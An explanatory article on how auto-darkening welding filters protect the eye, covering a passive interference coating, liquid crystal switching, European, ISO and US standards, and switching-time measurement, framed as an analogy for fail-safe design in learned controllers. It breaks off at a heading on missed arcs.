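# Fail-safe defaults in auto-darkening welding filters and in learned controllers

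## What does an auto-darkening welding filter do?

An auto-darkening welding filter is a window for a welding helmet that switches electronically from clear to dark when it senses a welding arc. Arc welding melts metal parts together with an electric discharge, which is very bright and gives off enough ultraviolet and infrared radiation to injure an unprotected eye. The filter lets a welder keep the helmet down throughout, because the window is light before the arc starts and very dark while it burns.

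A welder has to see the joint to put the electrode in the right place, but a fixed-shade lens dark enough for the arc shows almost nothing in ordinary workshop light. Takahashi, Nakashima and colleagues (2019) report in *Comprehensive analysis of hazard of ultraviolet radiation emitted during arc welding* that welders wait until just before they strike the arc to put on the shield, and often strike it too early by accident. Each exposure is brief, but a welder strikes many arcs in a day. In a 1980 Japanese survey that they cite, 86% of workers at welding sites had suffered eye inflammation from ultraviolet, and 45% had it at least once a month. A 1981 survey found that 92% of welders had had at least one of these flash burns. Most arc welders got the injury despite wearing face shields.

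### What the arc does to the eye

Ultraviolet does most of its damage at the front of the eye, where the cornea absorbs it. Palmer (1995) explains in *The optical properties of automatically darkening welding filters*, a master's thesis written at the Swedish filter maker Hörnell, that this hurts so much because the radiation kills cells in the outer layer and the eye sheds them, leaving nerve ends bare. Welders call the condition arc eye. Timofte Zorila, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in the medical review *Photic Retinopathy*, put the onset at 6 to 12 hours after exposure. A French-language clinical note, *Keratoconjunctivitis photoelectrica (arc eye)*, describes the typical patient as waking in violent pain at three in the morning. The signs clear up in two or three days. Because the pain is delayed, a welder can take a harmful dose without noticing it.

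The dose is small. Takahashi and colleagues put a detector half a metre from arcs on cast iron, about where a welder's face would be, and weighted each wavelength by the harm it does. They then divided the recommended daily limit, 3 millijoules per square centimetre, by the reading. The limit lasted between 1.4 and 67 seconds, depending on the welding process, the filler metal and the current. At 5 metres, ten times as far away, the inverse-square law makes those times a hundred times longer, so a bystander has somewhere between two minutes and two hours. (The paper prints 1,400 seconds for the shorter time, but a hundred times 1.4 is 140.)

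Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA) gives an even shorter time in *Hazards posed by optical radiation during welding*, reporting that exposure can pass the ultraviolet limit within milliseconds. The times probably differ partly because ultraviolet output rises with current, and the Japanese tests used only 100 and 150 amperes because cast iron tends to crack at higher currents.

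Visible light and much of the infrared go deeper, and the lens of the eye focuses them on the retina, where they can burn the tissue. According to Timofte Zorila and colleagues, most people with a retina injured by light from the sun, a laser or an arc recover within weeks to six months, though some damage is permanent. Blue light can also injure the retina chemically, without heating it. According to BAuA, a welding arc exceeds the blue-light limit in 1 to 5 seconds and the infrared limit in 1 to 100 minutes, and BAuA calls infrared a minor hazard by comparison.

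Glare is also a problem for welders. ANSI's *Occupational and Educational Personal Eye and Face Protection Devices* (2003), the American standard for protective eyewear, defines it as uncomfortably bright light without hazardous levels of ultraviolet or infrared. The iris cannot close far enough or fast enough for an arc, as the trade magazine ISHN explains in *What types of radiation are associated with welding*, so the light briefly blinds the welder and tires the eye. Glare of this kind need not injure the eye, but holding a live torch while dazzled is unsafe.

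### From the dark lens to the automatic filter

The older protection is a fixed pane of dark glass. A welder can hold it in one hand, which leaves only the other for the work, or wear it in a helmet. Some helmets have a light window and a dark one, and the welder has to shift their gaze from the light window to the dark one as the arc starts. Others have a hinge, so the welder lifts the helmet to look and lowers it to weld.

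Lowering the helmet by hand is hard because both hands are usually busy, so welders snap their necks forward to nod it down. Jamie Pearson, training director at Tulsa Welding School, told *Occupational Health & Safety* (*Through a Glass, Darkly*, 2005) that after seven or eight hours of nodding "you don't have a neck at the end of the day". Once the helmet is down, the welder can't see until the arc lights. Pearson had seen people lose jobs on pressurised pipe because they moved slightly in that moment and struck the arc outside the permitted zone.

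A lifted helmet also doesn't protect the welder from other people's arcs. According to figures that Palmer reproduces for stick welding of mild steel at 100 to 200 amperes, ten minutes of exposure at 10 metres reaches the American daily limit for ultraviolet. For an eight-hour shift, the safe distance is 70 metres, which is longer than many workshops.

Åke Hörnell, the founder of Speedglas, built a prototype automatic filter in 1976 from liquid crystal cells, polarising filters and electronics. His company, now part of 3M, put its first one on sale in 1981, according to Baker (2007) in *Benefits of autodarkening helmets come to light*. Palmer also gives 1981 as the year such filters reached the European market. Harvey Cross, who had learned to weld in the US Navy in 1962, told Occupational Health & Safety that he might have tried one of the early helmets, but with his eyes closed. Some early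 models behaved erratically when the welding current pulsed on and off, and bright outside light could interfere with others.

Welders adopted the automatic filter slowly. Palmer put its share of the world market at about 15% in 1995, and ten years later most welders still used fixed lenses, largely because of the price. In 2019 Takahashi and colleagues described the automatic helmet as increasingly mainstream and recommended it as an easy way to avoid exposure when striking the arc.

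An auto-darkening welding filter is clear until it detects an arc, then goes dark. CEN's *Personal eye-protection* (2003), the European standard for these filters, defines them as filters that switch to a lower transmittance when an arc ignites. ANSI calls the highest transmittance in operation the "light state" and the lowest the "dark state". So if the sensors miss an arc, the filter stays in its light state and the welder sees the arc through it.

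### The parts, from front to back

Light from the arc first meets an interference filter, a stack of very thin layers (aluminium oxide and silver in Palmer's version) that reflects ultraviolet and infrared regardless of the state of the rest of the device. The remaining light then reaches polarisers, plastic sheets that pass only light vibrating in one direction. The liquid crystal cells between the polarisers are thin films of rod-shaped molecules that rotate the direction of vibration unless a voltage lines the molecules up. Arc sensors around the edge of the window respond to ultraviolet, infrared or visible light, or in some designs to magnetic fields. The control electronics put a voltage on the cells when the sensor signal resembles that of an arc. Many circuits react only to flickering light, so steady workshop lamps do not trigger them. A battery powers the device, and in some models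 a solar cell lit by the arc recharges the battery.

The parts in that list provide two kinds of protection. The interference filter is a fixed layer, which is always in force and needs no detection, decision or power. The polarisers, cells, sensors, electronics and battery together form a switching layer, which gives full protection only after something detects the hazard. Similarly, a car's steel frame is there in every crash, while its airbag inflates only after a sensor detects the crash.

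### How dark is dark?

Welders describe darkness by shade number. If T is the fraction of visible light that a filter passes, the shade number S is

S = 1 + (7/3) log₁₀(1/T)

A filter that passes all the light has T = 1 and shade 1. The scale is logarithmic because the eye judges brightness roughly logarithmically, so equal steps in shade look like equal steps in darkness. Each step cuts the light by a factor of about 2.7, and seven steps cut it by a factor of exactly 1,000.

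For example, a filter may be shade 3 in its light state and shade 12 in its dark state. At shade 3, log₁₀(1/T) is 2 × 3/7, or about 0.857, so T is about 0.139 and the filter passes 13.9% of visible light. At shade 12, log₁₀(1/T) is 11 × 3/7, or about 4.714, so T is about 0.0000193 and the filter passes 0.0019%. The light state therefore passes about 7,200 times as much visible light as the dark state.

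Real filters only approximate these values because the standards allow a range for each shade number. In ISO's *Eye and face protection for occupational use* (2021), a welding filter marked 3 may pass 8.5% to 17.8% of the light, and one marked 12 may pass 0.0012% to 0.0032%. The first filter could therefore pass from about 2,700 to nearly 15,000 times as much light as the second.

The right shade depends on the welding process and the current, and the European recommendations in Palmer range from 5 to 14. Too light a shade gives the welder headaches from glare, and too dark a shade leads to poor work.

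A filter that never darkens can expose a welder to too much blue light, even though its ultraviolet and infrared protection is always on. Manufacturers like to cite that permanent protection when they describe darkening as a matter of comfort. Jim Harris, a product manager at Lincoln Electric, told Occupational Health & Safety that it is "purely a comfort issue", which is roughly fair for the brief flash before a working filter darkens. But if an arc exceeds the blue-light limit for a bare eye in 1 to 5 seconds, and a shade 3 window cuts blue light in the same proportion as other visible light, the shade formula implies that a welder staring through the window would reach the limit in about 7 to 36 seconds. A single weld can easily take longer than that. Most people would look away from so bright a light, but they would then be relying on their reflexes for protection.

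### Words for failure

Engineers call a design "fail-safe" if a specified failure leaves the system in a state that does no harm. On many gas hobs, a small sensor heated by the flame holds the gas valve open, so the valve shuts if the flame goes out or the sensor breaks. The hob is fail-safe against those two failures, but not against a leak in the pipe behind it. Palmer uses "fail safe" for a liquid crystal cell that turns dark when its electronics stop driving it, so the specified failure there is a loss of voltage.

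A system fails open if it allows an action when the check on that action stops working, and fails closed if it blocks the action. For example, a shop's card terminal that loses its connection to the bank fails open if it still accepts the payment and fails closed if it declines it. Neither is always the safe choice. An office door that stays locked in a power cut keeps burglars out, but it can trap people in a fire if there is no other way to release the lock.

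A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure because it has no safe state to switch to. An airliner that loses an engine in flight cannot stop where it is, so its designers make it able to fly on the remaining engine.

A learned controller is a program, such as a neural network, that chooses actions by rules fitted to data or experience. For example, a learned thermostat sets its heating schedule based on when people have turned the heating up. An ordinary thermostat follows a rule that somebody wrote down and can reread, whereas the learned one gets its rule from data and may behave oddly in a week unlike any it has recorded.

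The welding filter is a useful comparison for learned controllers because both rely on a part that must recognise a situation correctly before it can protect anyone, and that part sometimes makes errors. In the same window, the filter's designers included a second protection that works even when recognition fails. The question for learned controllers is how often their designers can add such a protection.

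## Which protection works without detecting the arc?

The interference filter at the front of the window, a coating on a sheet of glass, blocks ultraviolet and infrared without detecting anything.

### How the coating separates light by wavelength

The standard filter in Palmer's thesis has six layers of transparent aluminium oxide with five layers of silver between them. A thick layer of silver is a mirror, but a very thin one lets some light through. Light that gets past one silver layer bounces back and forth in the aluminium oxide between that layer and the next, and a little escapes forwards on every round trip. If a round trip is a whole number of wavelengths long, the escaping waves are in step and add up, so light of that wavelength passes. If they are out of step, they largely cancel, and the coating reflects the light.

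Physicists call a pair of partial mirrors like this a Fabry-Pérot interferometer. If the gap between the mirrors has thickness d, and the material in it slows light by a factor n, the wavelengths λ that pass best are roughly those for which

2 × n × d = m × λ

where m is 1, 2, 3 and so on. (The waves also shift where they meet the silver, which changes the best thickness but not the argument.) A designer can choose d so that m = 1 falls on green light of about 550 nanometres, where the eye is most sensitive. No longer wavelength can then satisfy the equation, because m cannot be smaller than 1. That is why the coating reflects infrared.

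With m = 2, the equation gives another peak at about 275 nanometres, which is ultraviolet and close to the wavelength that harms the cornea most. Palmer confirms that these extra peaks exist, but glass and other transparent materials absorb ultraviolet so strongly that the peaks do not show up in the finished window. The ultraviolet protection therefore comes from the coating and the glass together, both of which are passive.

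The main peak is broad. A designer can adjust the thickness of each layer so that the coating's transmission roughly follows the sensitivity of the eye, which is high for green and falls towards red and blue. The reflected light contains little green, so the filter looks pinkish red from the outside.

The coating, made of silver and aluminium oxide, also blocks some of the light that the welder wants. It typically passes only 40% to 70% of the light even at its best wavelength. By the shade formula, that loss is equivalent to between a third of a shade and nearly a whole shade.

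The polarisers block more light than the coating does. Palmer's sheets pass 38% of ordinary light. Half of ordinary light vibrates in the wrong direction, so the same sheet passes about 76% of light that already vibrates in the right one. A leaflet on ManualsOnline for Speedglas filters, which come from the company where Palmer worked, lists three polarisers in each filter. Three of Palmer's sheets in a row would pass 38% × 76% × 76%, or about 22%, and the coating would reduce that to between 9% and 15%, which corresponds to a shade of 2.9 to 3.5. A light state of about shade 3 was therefore close to the clearest that these materials allowed.

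### What the rules require

In October 1984 John Engelberger, president of the Pennsylvania company Enerjee, asked the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) whether the Speedglas, an early auto-darkening helmet, met its rules. OSHA (1984) replied that its standards required "full protection at all times, powered and unpowered" against ultraviolet and infrared. The agency relied on the company's brochure, had no laboratory of its own to check the lens, and stressed that it was giving an opinion, not an approval.

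OSHA was more relaxed about visible light. It accepted a delay of 0.01 seconds before the filter darkened, because only green and yellow light could get through at high intensity in that moment. (The online copy of the letter twice gives the darkness of the filter as "shade S". Shades are numbers, so the S is presumably a misread 5.)

CEN's 2003 standard sets numerical limits based on the same idea. An ordinary welding lens has ultraviolet and infrared limits that depend on its shade, so a darker lens must block more of this invisible radiation. An automatic filter has several shades, and the standard requires it to meet the limits for its darkest state in every state.

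To see how strict this is, compare what an ordinary shade 3 lens and an ordinary shade 13 lens may let through:

| Radiation | Shade 3, at most | Shade 13, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ultraviolet up to 313 nm | 0.0003% | 0.0003% |
| Ultraviolet at 365 nm | 2.8% | 0.00044% |
| Infrared, 780 to 1,400 nm, European limits of 1992 (Palmer) | 12% | 0.014% |
| Infrared, 780 to 1,400 nm, limits of 2021 (ISO) | 9% | 1% |

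Under CEN's rule, a filter that switches between shades 3 and 13 has to meet the shade 13 limits for ultraviolet and infrared even in its light state, when it is only a shade 3 for visible light. At 365 nanometres, in the ultraviolet, the shade 13 transmittance limit is about 6,400 times lower than the shade 3 limit.

The rule doesn't affect the shortest ultraviolet, because every shade up to 13 has the same transmission limit there, 0.0003%. The strongest arc that Takahashi and colleagues measured reached the daily exposure limit for an unprotected eye in 1.4 seconds at half a metre. If all of its ultraviolet lay below 313 nanometres, and a lens let through the full 0.0003%, the same dose would take about 130 hours.

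The darkest-state rule matters for long-wave ultraviolet and infrared. Palmer mentions speculation that long-wave ultraviolet contributes to cataracts over many years, and a welder may spend much of the day looking through the filter in its light state while others weld nearby. If the strict limits applied only after darkening, they would not cover most of those hours.

An earlier edition of the standard also set requirements for both states, and Palmer concluded from it that the window has to contain an interference filter, or something similar, that reflects ultraviolet and infrared at all times. 3M's data for its Speedglas filters fit this. The company lists a light state of shade 3, but permanent ultraviolet and infrared protection of shade 13 for models that darken as far as shade 13, and of shade 12 for those that stop at shade 12.

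#### The standards in force now

ISO's 2021 standard, prepared with CEN, has replaced CEN's own standard in Europe. Estonia's standards body, for example, withdrew the CEN standard in May 2022, but the old standard kept its legal role for longer. Manufacturers can show that protective equipment meets EU law by following a standard that the European Commission has listed. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/941* (2023) listed the ISO standard and let manufacturers keep using the CEN one for this purpose until 11 November 2025. The EU's legal database now marks that decision as no longer in force, though the decision's consolidated text of April 2026 still lists the ISO standard.

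ISO describes an automatic filter as a combination of passive filters and a variable filter. The passive filters reduce ultraviolet and infrared to safe levels "even in the inactivated light state", and the variable filter cuts the brightness once the arc has started.

ISO takes the same approach to the small side windows that some helmets have so that the welder can notice people and vehicles. These windows do not switch. The fraction of blue light they pass can be up to 5,000 times the fraction of visible light that the darkest main filter passes. With a shade 13 main filter, which nominally passes 0.00072% of visible light, the limit is 3.6%. But for ultraviolet and near infrared, the side windows must meet the limits of the darkest main filter. ISO adds that welders may want to cover them when others are welding alongside.

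ISO's newer limits let a shade 13 filter transmit up to 1% of infrared, about 70 times the 0.014% allowed by the European limits of 1992, though they are slightly stricter at shade 3. The looser limit probably does little harm if BAuA is right that infrared is a minor hazard compared with ultraviolet and blue light.

The current US standard is ANSI/ISEA Z87.1-2025, which the safety equipment industry's association announced in January 2026 (ISEA, 2026). ISEA says the main changes are clearer markings; updated wording on impact tests, lens performance and coverage; and closer alignment with related standards. ANSI's table of contents shows that the 2003 edition, which federal workplace rules made legally binding, already had a separate clause on how much light automatic filters may pass.

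According to the equipment maker Miller (MillerWelds), the American standard ensures "100% ultraviolet and infrared filtering regardless of shade setting". A second Miller article, *1/1/1/1 Welding Helmet Clarity Ratings*, adds that the lens protects the eyes passively even if it is malfunctioning or off. The 100% figure is a marketing exaggeration, since every real filter lets a little radiation through and the European and ISO limits allow for it. The claim that this filtering does not depend on the shade setting agrees with the European rule and with OSHA's 1984 letter.

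### When the coating is damaged or missing

A fixed layer protects without detecting the arc, but only if it is present and intact. The first and last aluminium oxide layers in Palmer's coating add strength and have no optical purpose. Aluminium oxide is used because it sticks to glass better than silver does and withstands its surroundings better. Even so, long exposure to humidity destroys many kinds of film, and heat makes the damage worse. In 1995 manufacturers were still trying out barrier films to keep moisture out.

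The replaceable cover plate in front of the filter also helps. ISO requires ordinary welding lenses to keep their ultraviolet and infrared protection after long exposure to ultraviolet, but it exempts automatic filters from that test because they sit behind cover plates. CEN's 2003 standard did include automatic filters in its ultraviolet test. ISO's exemption is reasonable, but it assumes that the welder keeps the plate in place.

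Damage to the coating is also harder to notice than a failure to darken. If the window stays clear when the arc starts, the welder is dazzled and knows at once that something is wrong. A leak of ultraviolet or infrared is invisible, and by the time arc eye starts to hurt, the welder may no longer connect it with the helmet. If the coating failed, the glass would still absorb a good deal of ultraviolet, but it would give less protection against near infrared, which ordinary glass lets through.

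For the same reason, a buyer can't tell by looking whether a cheap filter has a proper coating. The British government's *Product Safety Report* on auto-darkening welding goggles sold through eBay shows how regulators deal with this. It classed the goggles as a serious risk to sight because the seller had not supplied the documents and markings that would show an independent body had assessed them. eBay removed the listing, and the report requires the goggles to be destroyed.

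The notice includes no measurement of the lens, so the goggles may have blocked ultraviolet perfectly well or hardly at all. The case is evidence only that a check was missing. But when users can't see a hazard, they have to rely mostly on the check, so it makes sense to treat a missing check as a danger in itself.

It is hard to say how common such products are. *Review your PPE to ensure compliance*, by the safety equipment maker JSP, reports that almost 90% of the items in one class of protective equipment failed to comply when a British regulator bought samples in 2021. The regulator chose types of equipment that often appeared on its recall list, and the figure is not specific to welding filters, so it is a poor guide to the average helmet, though a better guide to what an incautious buyer can find online.

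### Why visible light needs a switch

The coating can block ultraviolet and infrared all the time because the welder doesn't need either one to see the joint. It also dims visible light, but this is a side effect of the materials, and better coatings can reduce it. Designers can use permanent protection like this wherever nobody uses the dangerous part of something. For example, a mechanical stop can keep a machine's arm out of a walkway it never has to enter.

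A coating can't block the arc's visible glare without also blocking the image of the joint, because both arrive at the same wavelengths. If it blocked enough green light to make the arc comfortable to look at, it would be a fixed shade 12 lens, and the welder would again have to lift the helmet to find the joint.

Blue light falls in between because it is both harmful and visible. A coating that follows the eye's sensitivity will block more blue than green, and ISO requires every welding filter to pass a smaller share of hazard-weighted blue light than of visible light. The earlier estimate of 7 to 36 seconds to reach the blue-light limit through a shade 3 window was based on equal reductions in both, so a filter that complies with ISO's rule will allow somewhat longer. If its share of blue were a third of its share of visible light, the times would be about 22 to 108 seconds, which is still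 short enough to matter to someone who welds all day with a filter that has stopped darkening.

Designers could block nearly all the blue light permanently, but the welder would then be less able to tell colours apart. That would create a new hazard, because the welder might not make out a warning lamp across the workshop. ISO code letters on filters already indicate this effect. W means that the filter can affect how well the wearer detects signal lights, and WL means that it changes this very little.

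The fixed layer can block all but a trace of the ultraviolet, most of the infrared and some of the blue. The filter has to let the rest of the light through until the arc starts and then block it, so it must darken in time.

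## How quickly must the filter darken?

Under the European limits, a filter that goes from shade 3 to shade 12 must not let in more light while darkening than it would in 5 milliseconds at shade 3. In that time, the sensors have to detect the arc, the electronics have to recognise it, and the liquid crystal has to darken.

### Picking up the arc

Palmer compares several kinds of arc sensor and finds a weakness in each of the main ones. An arc gives off a lot of ultraviolet, but clear plastic absorbs it, so an ultraviolet sensor can't sit behind a plastic cover. Welding spatter and dirt land directly on the sensor, which becomes less sensitive with use.

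An infrared sensor can sit behind a cheap plastic cover that the welder replaces when it gets dirty. However, filament lamps also give off a lot of infrared, which can trigger the filter when there is no arc. Other sensors respond to visible light, so bright lamps and windows can presumably trigger them in the same way. A magnetic sensor responds to the field around the welding current, so it can still work when an object hides the arc from view. Palmer concludes that no single type of sensor suits every welding process in every workshop, and that a combination would work best.

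The simplest circuit darkens the filter whenever the sensor signal passes a threshold. Palmer calls this manual triggering, because the welder has to set the threshold to suit the surroundings. A setting that works in a dim corner may be too low beside a sunny window.

Automatic triggering avoids some of this adjustment. The circuit removes the steady part of the signal and responds only to the fluctuations, which are characteristic of welding. Suppose sunlight gives a constant signal of 100 units and an arc adds a flickering 20. A threshold circuit has to distinguish 120 from 100 and needs a new setting when a cloud passes, whereas a circuit that removes the steady part has to distinguish 20 from roughly zero. However, it also responds to other flickering lights.

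### Turning the liquid crystal dark

A liquid crystal cell consists of two glass plates with a film of liquid crystal between them, 4 micrometres thick in many of Palmer's experiments. Each plate has a transparent electrode and a polymer coating on its inner face. A velvet-covered drum rubs the coating in one direction, and the rod-shaped molecules next to the coating tend to line up with that direction. In the standard cell the two rubbing directions are at right angles, so the molecules in between make a quarter turn from one plate to the other, like the steps of a spiral staircase.

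The cell sits between two polarisers that are also at right angles, or "crossed". If the first polariser passes only light that vibrates vertically, the second passes only light that vibrates horizontally. With nothing between them, they would block almost all light. The twisted molecules in the cell turn the vibration through 90 degrees, so the light gets through the second polariser and the window is clear.

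A voltage between the electrodes turns most of the molecules to point from one plate towards the other, which undoes their twisted arrangement. The light then keeps vibrating vertically, so the second polariser absorbs it.

Engineers call a cell "normally white" if it is clear without a voltage. Palmer found that a filter needs at least one such cell to meet the European switching limits, because cells that are dark without a voltage generally darken more slowly.

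One of the 4-micrometre cells changed little below 2 volts or above about 8 volts. At 10 volts the cell, together with its polarisers and interference filter, was darker than shade 11. Between 2 and 8 volts the molecules turn only part of the way, which allows one filter to offer several dark shades.

The electronics keep reversing the voltage, because a constant voltage would pull charged impurities towards the plates. Charges trapped there could keep a field across the crystal after the voltage was removed, and interfere with switching. Reversing the voltage doesn't undo the darkening, because the molecules line up with the field whichever way it points.

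#### What makes a cell fast

Palmer measured how long cells of different thickness took to darken at different voltages, and found that the switching time t follows

t ∝ d² / V²

where d is the thickness of the liquid crystal and V is the voltage. Halving the thickness cuts the time to a quarter, and so does doubling the voltage.

Voltage is the easier of the two to change. Designers can start the cell with a short pulse of up to 24 volts, lasting several milliseconds, and then drop to a lower voltage that holds it dark. By the formula, a cell at 24 volts darkens nine times as fast as the same cell at 8 volts. (The measurements themselves ran from 5 to 12.5 volts, so this is an extrapolation.)

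Thickness is harder to reduce, because a very thin cell doesn't rotate the light fully and the light state becomes dimmer. Liquid crystal slows light by different amounts depending on whether the light vibrates along the molecules or across them. If Δn is the difference between the two refractive indices, a standard quarter-turn cell first reaches its best transmission for green light when

Δn × d = 0.476 micrometres

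For a material with Δn of 0.12, that means a thickness of about 4 micrometres. Palmer describes materials with Δn up to about 0.30, which would allow a thickness of about 1.6 micrometres. If nothing else about the material changed, the thinner cell would darken about six times as fast.

Thin cells are also hard to make. Splinters from the edges of the glass can get between the plates and hold them apart. On a modern production line in 1995, as many as one in five 4-micrometre cells could fail the first inspection, while thicker cells failed far less often. A thin cell also draws more current, which shortens battery life.

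Every liquid crystal cell switches more slowly in the cold, because the liquid crystal becomes more viscous and its molecules take longer to turn. A helmet left in a van on a winter night will therefore be slowest to darken for the first welds of the morning. CEN's 2003 standard requires manufacturers to test the switching time at −5 °C and 55 °C. They may test at 10 °C instead of −5 °C, but Palmer notes that under the earlier edition, manufacturers who did so could sell the filter only for use at 10 °C or above.

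#### Dark, but not equally dark everywhere

The formula describes light that goes straight through the window. At the lower voltages that variable-shade filters use, the molecules remain tilted and can still change the vibration of light arriving at an angle. Towards the corners, the window may look lighter on one side than on the other.

CEN has an optional grading for how much a filter's transmittance varies with angle. In class 1, the transmittance at angles up to 15 degrees may differ from the straight-through value by a factor of 2.68, which is one shade. In class 2 the factor is 7.2, or two shades, and in class 3 it is 19.3, or three. All the Speedglas filters in a 3M data sheet are in class 2, so a window set to shade 12 could be as light as shade 10 for light arriving at an angle.

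### How to measure the switching time

A filter darkens along a curve, so engineers have to decide which part of the curve to time. CEN defines the switching time tₛ as

tₛ = (1/τ₁) ∫ τ(t) dt

where τ(t) is the fraction of visible light that the filter passes at time t after the arc ignites, and τ₁ is the fraction it passes in the light state. The integral runs from ignition, at t = 0, until τ(t) has fallen to three times τ₂, the fraction that the filter passes in its darkest state.

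For an arc of constant brightness, the integral adds up the light that gets through while the filter darkens. Dividing by τ₁ converts this total to an equivalent time in the light state. A switching time of 5 milliseconds means the filter let in as much light as if it had stayed fully light for 5 milliseconds and then gone dark at once.

CEN uses an integral because the glare from a short flash is roughly proportional to the brightness multiplied by the duration, and because different designs darken along very different curves. Suppose that a filter stays fully light for 1 millisecond while its electronics respond. It then darkens by a factor of e, which is about 2.7 or roughly one shade, every millisecond until it approaches shade 12. There are at least three ways to state its speed:

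| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Time from ignition until the filter is within a factor of three of its darkest state | 8.8 ms |
| Time for the transmittance to fall from 90% to 10% of its light-state value | 2.2 ms |
| CEN's integral | 2.0 ms |

The first method overstates the glare because the filter is already quite dark for most of the 8.8 milliseconds. Palmer reports that many authors use the second method. Its result is close to the integral here only by coincidence, because it ignores the first millisecond, when the window is lightest, and would give the same result even if the electronics took a full second to respond. The integral includes that first millisecond in full and gives little weight to the long, dark period that follows.

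The measured switching time also depends on when timing starts. Palmer's version of the formula, which follows the 1993 edition of the standard, measures from when the cell is activated. This is sensible for comparing cells on a bench, but it leaves out the time the sensor takes to detect the arc. The 2003 edition measures from when the arc ignites, so a slow sensor lengthens the measured time.

Under the standard, timing ends when transmittance falls to three times its value in the darkest state, about 1.1 shades short of fully dark. The measurement needs some end point, and very little light gets through the filter by then.

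#### The European limits

The maximum switching time depends on the light state and the darkest state. The table lists some of CEN's limits for filters with a light state of shade 3 or 4. The last column converts the shade 3 limit into how long the dark filter would take to pass the same amount of light.

| Darkest state | Limit from shade 4 | Limit from shade 3 | Shade 3 limit as time in the dark state |
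|---|---|---|---|
| Shade 8 | 500 ms | 300 ms | 42 s |
| Shade 10 | 70 ms | 40 ms | 40 s |
| Shade 12 | 10 ms | 5 ms | 36 s |
| Shade 13 | 4 ms | 2 ms | 39 s |

A shade 12 filter transmits about 7,200 times as much light in its light state as in its dark state, so 5 milliseconds in the light state lets through as much light as 0.005 × 7,200, or 36 seconds, in the dark state.

The limits in milliseconds differ by a factor of 150, but the times in the last column are nearly the same. For all ten dark states that the standard lists for a shade 3 filter, from shade 7 to shade 16, the times lie between 36 and 42 seconds. The standard therefore allows a shade 3 filter to let in about as much light while it darkens as the welder will then see in 40 seconds of welding. Darker filters have to be faster because welders use them for brighter arcs.

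CEN notes that the limits in the table are based on half a second of glare when the arc ignites, and cites a 1989 paper by Buhr and Sutter. The limits therefore do not mark the point at which the eye is injured. A filter that slightly exceeds its limit is unpleasant to use, but not necessarily dangerous.

#### A filter on sale

3M lists a switching time of 0.1 milliseconds for all the Speedglas filters in the same data sheet, which is one-fiftieth of the limit for a filter that goes from shade 3 to shade 12. While switching, such a filter lets through as much visible light as it would in about 0.7 seconds in the dark state, compared with 36 seconds for a filter that switches right at the limit.

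The two figures aren't quite comparable, because 3M's applies at 23 °C and the European limit also applies in the cold. 3M grades these filters under the European standard, so one that darkens to shade 13 should stay within 2 milliseconds at the cold test temperature. But a buyer can't tell from the room-temperature figure whether the time in the cold is close to 0.1 milliseconds or close to 2.

ISO's 2021 standard has its own clause on switching time. It also keeps −5 °C to 55 °C as the range in which welders are meant to use their protective equipment. ISO reviewed the standard in 2024 and left it unchanged.

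### How much light gets in when an arc starts?

The switching time describes only the filter. Converting it into seconds of dark-state light assumes that the arc is equally bright throughout, but many arcs flare up as they ignite.

Polish researchers measured this flare for *Ignition of Welding Arc and UV Actinic Hazard Evaluation* (2019). They welded construction steel in a darkened laboratory, using a pulsed current at five settings from 70 to 240 amperes. Their spectrometer needed a second for each reading, so they added a fast light meter behind a filter that passes ultraviolet. The flare lasted 9 to 15 milliseconds. In an earlier study of three welding processes, they had taken one reading every 20 milliseconds, too slowly to trace the shape of the peak properly. That study found that ultraviolet during ignition was 1.2 to 5 times as strong as afterwards, and 26 times in the worst case.

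A filter that switches in 5 milliseconds may let in a good part of such a flare, whereas one that switches in 0.1 milliseconds is dark for most of it. If visible light flares by the same factor of 1.2 to 5, the slower filter would let in as much light while switching as it does in 43 seconds to 3 minutes of steady welding once dark, compared with 36 seconds without a flare. But the flares were measured in ultraviolet, and visible light may behave differently.

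#### Repeated strikes

The Polish researchers estimated that one ignition exposes an unprotected eye to an ultraviolet dose of 0.26 to 1.12 joules per square metre, including exposure during the time it takes a person to blink or turn away. The daily limit is 30 joules per square metre, so between 27 and 115 strikes would reach it. They also cite a 1985 study by Eriksen, in which a single ignition of less than 50 milliseconds went well over the limit. A switch would have to be extremely fast and never miss an arc to prevent such exposure, so it helps that a fixed layer blocks the ultraviolet whether or not the filter has darkened.

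There appears to be no published measurement of how much visible light reaches a welder's eye through a switching filter over a day of repeated strikes. Few researchers have studied the moment of ignition, even with bare arcs. The Polish researchers searched the literature on the ultraviolet or blue-light hazard of ignition and found only Eriksen's paper and their own 2018 conference paper.

Suppose a welder strikes 500 arcs in a shift, using a filter that takes the full 5 milliseconds allowed to darken from shade 3 to shade 12. The welder sees the arcs through the light filter for a total of 2.5 seconds, which lets through about as much light as five hours of watching an arc through the dark filter. With a switching time of 0.1 milliseconds, the total falls to 0.05 seconds, equivalent to about six minutes through the dark filter.

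Blue light from an arc would reach the daily limit after about 7 to 36 seconds of looking through a shade 3 window, according to the earlier estimate. The slow filter's total of 2.5 seconds is below that range. If the flare made every flash five times as bright, the total would be equivalent to 12.5 seconds, which is too much for the most hazardous arcs. The fast filter's total would still be equivalent to only a quarter of a second. A switching time near the legal maximum might therefore matter to somebody who makes hundreds of short welds a day. The best filters make the flash negligible for blue light, as long as they detect every arc.

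### Why the filter waits before it clears

When the arc stops, the electronics remove the voltage and the molecules return to their twisted arrangement. This takes roughly ten times as long as darkening. A stronger pulse at the start doesn't shorten this time, since Palmer found that the relaxation time didn't depend on the voltage that had held the cell dark.

Manufacturers add a further delay on purpose. 3M lists 40 to 1,300 milliseconds for its 9100 filters, 60 to 250 for its SL filter, 100 to 250 for the 100V, and a choice of 100 or 200 for the 100S.

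The delay before the filter clears prevents flicker when the arc dims or goes out briefly. In pulsed TIG welding, which uses a tungsten electrode that doesn't melt into the joint, the current rises and falls many times during one weld. Suppose the arc is too faint to detect for 200 milliseconds in every pulse. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the filter starts to clear in each gap, and the welder gets a new flash when the current rises. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the filter stays dark throughout.

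A long delay also has a drawback, because the welder can't see much until it ends. Someone putting a row of small tack welds along a seam needs to find the next spot quickly and will want a short delay. On a long weld with a pulsing current, an extra half second of darkness at the end hardly matters.

CEN's 2003 standard has a clause on switching time but none on the delay before the filter lightens after the arc stops. ISO's newer standard covers both in one clause, where the delay is named "holding time".

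An auto-darkening filter can darken in a fraction of a millisecond but may take more than a second to clear. This makes sense because a filter that clears too early leaves the welder looking at a live arc through a light window, which is worse than having to wait for one that clears late.

### Missed arcs and false alarms

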